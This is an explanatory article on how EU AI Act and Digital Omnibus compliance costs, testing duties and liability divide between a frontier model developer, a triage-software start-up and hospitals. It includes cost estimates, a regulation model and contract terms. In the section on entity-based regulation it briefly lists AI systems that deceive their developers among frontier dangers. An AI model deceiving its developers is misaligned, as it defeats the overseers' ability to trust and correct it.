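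In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specified that the original maker must give such a hospital technical documentation, explain known weaknesses and provide access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, so a single sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could leave the hospital to do all the work.

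The triage company has a better claim to help from the model's developer. The two must sign an agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply. The Omnibus doesn't set a price for that help, and a start-up has little bargaining power with a frontier developer.

### Paying for the assessment

Before selling the tool, the company must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a step known as conformity assessment. Providers can do this themselves for most uses on the high-risk list. But triage software usually also counts as a medical device, and most such software needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that charges the company a fee to check its product against EU law. Under the Omnibus, a system that is both on the high-risk list and a medical device follows the medical device procedure, so one assessment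 can cover both sets of requirements.

The Act requires lower assessment fees for small and medium-sized companies, in proportion to their size. It provides no money to cover the difference, so notified bodies must earn less or charge larger clients more. The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized companies use simpler quality management. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says some relief now extends to "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These companies get shorter documentation forms and lower caps on fines.

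A shortage of assessors could cancel out some of these savings. Notified bodies for medical devices and similar products can assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in regulated products begin. Bodies that have not qualified under the AI Act itself by the end of that period would have to stop assessing high-risk AI, so companies might face higher fees and longer waits.

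Taxpayers fund most of the supervision. According to Orrick, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them, can recover its costs only if it establishes that a system breaks the rules.

### The new dates

The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| What the duties cover | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
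|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The triage tool is a regulated product and its use is also listed in the Act, so its maker would be prudent to prepare for December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so for now the Act places more of the work on the model's developer than it eventually will.

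High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a system qualifies if at least one unit of the same type and model was on sale before that date. The exemption could reward a company for keeping an old base model. If switching to a newer, safer one counts as a significant change, the company would have to meet every requirement at once, while a competitor that left its tool unchanged would remain exempt.

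### What compliance might cost

The best-known estimates of the EU AI Act's cost date from 2021, when it was still a proposal. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller estimated that the Act would cost a small or medium-sized company up to €400,000 for a high-risk system. Both this figure and the €31 billion total drew on a study that the research institute CEPS carried out with two partners for the European Commission.

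CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) calls the €31 billion estimate by Mueller, who worked for the Center for Data Innovation, grossly exaggerated. The study behind the estimate had found that compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if the company met none of the requirements already, and had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. CEPS believes that Mueller applied the 17% to all AI investment, which would imply investment of about €182 billion. Applying it to a tenth of that gives €3.1 billion, and the total would be lower still if some companies already met some of the requirements.

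The €400,000 appears to combine a one-off cost with a yearly one. The study estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The higher setup estimate plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,400. Over five years, a company without an existing system would pay €550,000 to €687,000, but the same system could serve all its products.

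In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended counting the cost of quality management. Commission staff replied that this would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had quality management systems. The staff are right about the triage company, because medical-device law already requires such a system and the AI Act lets the company add to it. A start-up selling recruitment software may not have one.

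For model developers, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated compliance at 0.07 to 1.34% of the capital cost of building a model. It assumed five full-time staff working for three months at San Francisco salaries, and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. The estimate was for a draft of the Act, and the tests of 2026 are more demanding, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

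### The Commission's estimate of savings

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats the original estimate that providers of high-risk systems would spend at most €100 million to €500 million a year on compliance, plus about €100 million on verification. It also estimates how much the proposed Omnibus would save.

| Proposed change | Saving per year | Main assumption |
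|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
| Delay high-risk duties until standards are ready | €68–204 million | Costs would otherwise be 34% higher |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million | 55 officials do the work of 117 |
| Simplify documents for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each |
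| Drop registration of some exempt systems | €0.15 million | 1,485 companies save €100 each |

The total saving is about €297 million to €433 million, and between half and three quarters of it comes from the training duty, which applies to deployers as well as providers. The final law softened this duty instead of removing it. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee any particular level, so the real saving from this duty is probably well below €222.75 million.

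The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early compliance. The survey asked how much costs would rise without technical standards. A fifth of respondents expected a rise of over 80%, 13% expected 50 to 80%, and 27% expected 20 to 50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission's average can be reproduced by using 80, 65 and 35% for the three groups and zero for everyone else:

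0.200 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34

The companies that gave no figure did not forecast zero, and leaving them out raises the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 15 companies, nine of which gave a figure, so neither average is very reliable.

In the same survey, about 36% of respondents put the yearly cost of the training duty at €10,000 or less, 17% at €10,000 to €50,000, and 8% at more than €100,000. Because nearly half the companies surveyed had more than 750 staff, the Commission assumed a much lower average of €1,000. Adjusting downward is reasonable, but the amount is a guess.

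The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the European Commission's savings estimates as "overly simplistic and one-sided", because legal uncertainty and other negative effects could outweigh the savings. The saving of up to €5 billion by 2029, announced in the Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), covers the whole package of digital reforms, not just the AI Act.

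Industry figures are much higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that estimates a company's operating cost at €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification. Certificates under the Act can last four or five years, so if the €200,000 bought a five-year certificate, the total yearly cost would be closer to €140,000.

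### The deployer's share

A provider pays for a system's compliance once, while every organisation that uses the system has to oversee it every year. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance and verification would cost a provider about €9,000 to €14,500 for an average high-risk system. It put human oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each user. If F is the provider's cost, u the yearly cost to each deployer, N the number of deployers and T the number of years, the deployers' share is

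NTu / (F + NTu)

The table uses u = €6,500 and T = 5. F is €12,000 in the middle column, where the provider already has a quality management system, and about €630,000 in the right-hand column, where the provider has to build and maintain one.

| Hospitals using the tool | Deployers' share, system already in place | Deployers' share, new system needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 34% |
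| 100 | Over 99% | 84% |

Deployers together may therefore pay most of the direct cost of a popular tool, even though the Act gives the provider far more duties. Each hospital's share is modest, at about €32,500 over five years. These figures leave out the developer's tests of the base model, which serve millions of other users. They may also overstate the hospital's additional cost, since a nurse would have supervised triage even without AI. But the hospital also bears any costs the provider passes on in its price.

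### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A rule aimed only at the company that adapts a model can reduce the safety of the final product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general-purpose developer that first brings a product to safety level β₀, and a specialist, like the triage company, that then raises it to β₁. Revenue grows with the final level of safety, and the developer receives a share δ of it. The developer's profit is

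δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

and the specialist's is

(1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. Because the contributions are squared, each extra unit costs more than the last, and two companies can reach a given level more cheaply than one.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally, then without regulation each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist complies because it still earns a tiny profit, and the product ends up at 0.49.

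| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 from the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 from the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

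Laufer and colleagues use the 0.49 floor and the joint rule as examples, and the other rows follow from their formulas. The 0.49 floor barely reduces safety, but a floor of 0.38 reduces it by about a quarter. A strict rule on the specialist alone produces a safe product but eliminates the specialist's profit. Regulating both companies produces the same safety and leaves both better off than with no rule, because neither can leave the work to the other.

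With these cost formulas, some weak floor reduces safety for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. The result also depends on the developer moving first, its safety work substituting for the specialist's, and the specialist complying instead of leaving the market. Those assumptions fit some kinds of safety work better than others. A developer might well skip tests of medical accuracy if it knew every medical customer had to run them, but it would be unlikely to drop its defences against cyberattacks because of a rule for triage software, since the same model serves programmers, banks and the public.

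All the evidence comes from theory and simulation. In simulations that add performance as a second goal, a developer with no safety rule works only on performance and leaves safety to the regulated specialist. The EU AI Act regulates both companies, which avoids the simplest version of this problem, but its duties for model developers concern large-scale dangers more than whether a model ranks patients correctly.

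### Regulating the developer or the use

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it. They argue that rules on how AI is used impose compliance costs on everyone who adopts it. These costs deter adoption, which hurts developers too, even though such rules may look gentle on them. They cite the EU AI Act and several American state bills as examples.

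They also doubt that rules should depend on the properties of a particular model, such as the compute used to train it. A system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the compute used to run it, so a threshold based on training compute can soon be out of date. They suggest basing the threshold instead on, for example, a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute. In the United States, this would cover perhaps five to ten companies, all of which could afford to comply. It would also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems.

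The main objection is that only the deployer knows how people use the system. A frontier developer can't see how many nurses are on duty in a hospital at three in the morning, or whether they follow the tool's advice when they are tired. Privacy law may also prevent the hospital from sending the developer the patient records it would need to find out. If the hospital had no duties, nobody would be responsible for checking these things.

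The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with dangers such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that deceive their developers. They leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and they don't claim that developer-based rules should be the only ones.

A sensible division of testing depends on whether a test would have the same result everywhere. If 1,000 hospitals each spent €20,000 checking whether the same base model helps with cyberattacks, they would spend €20 million on a question that the developer could answer once. Each hospital does have to check for itself whether its staff trust the triage tool too much, because the answer differs between hospitals. The triage company should test the tool's accuracy, because it can do so across many kinds of patient and share the results with every customer.

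### Contracts, liability and insurance

Contracts can shift these costs after the law has assigned them. A hospital may demand an indemnity, which is a promise that the seller will cover certain losses, but the seller can pay only as much as its assets and insurance allow. Large hospital groups can negotiate such terms, while small clinics usually have to accept the seller's standard contract.

An indemnity can also require the customer to do more testing. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, introduced in 2023, Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI's output and to pay any resulting damages. Customers that build their own products on its models must use the safeguards Microsoft specifies, test the product for copied material at their own expense and keep the results. The commitment covers only copyright claims, so it would not help a hospital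 whose patient was harmed.

Limits on liability move costs from AI developers to the firms that deploy their systems. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 capped each side's liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the triage company pays a developer €100,000 a year under a contract with such a cap, and a court orders the company to pay injured patients €2 million. If its insurance covers €1 million and it recovers €100,000 from the developer, it must pay the remaining €900,000 itself. If it goes bankrupt instead, the patients may go without compensation or try to recover the money from the hospital.

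But a cap agreed between two companies doesn't bind the patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient can claim from the manufacturer of a defective product, and also from the maker of a defective component, without proving negligence. The base model could count as a component. A hospital that substantially modifies the tool may become liable as a manufacturer, much as it would become a provider under the AI Act.

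Insurance spreads such losses over many companies, but only if the policy covers AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. A company whose insurer adopts one must buy separate cover or bear the risk itself. A hospital should therefore ask to see the triage company's policy before relying on an indemnity, and check its own policy for the same exclusion.
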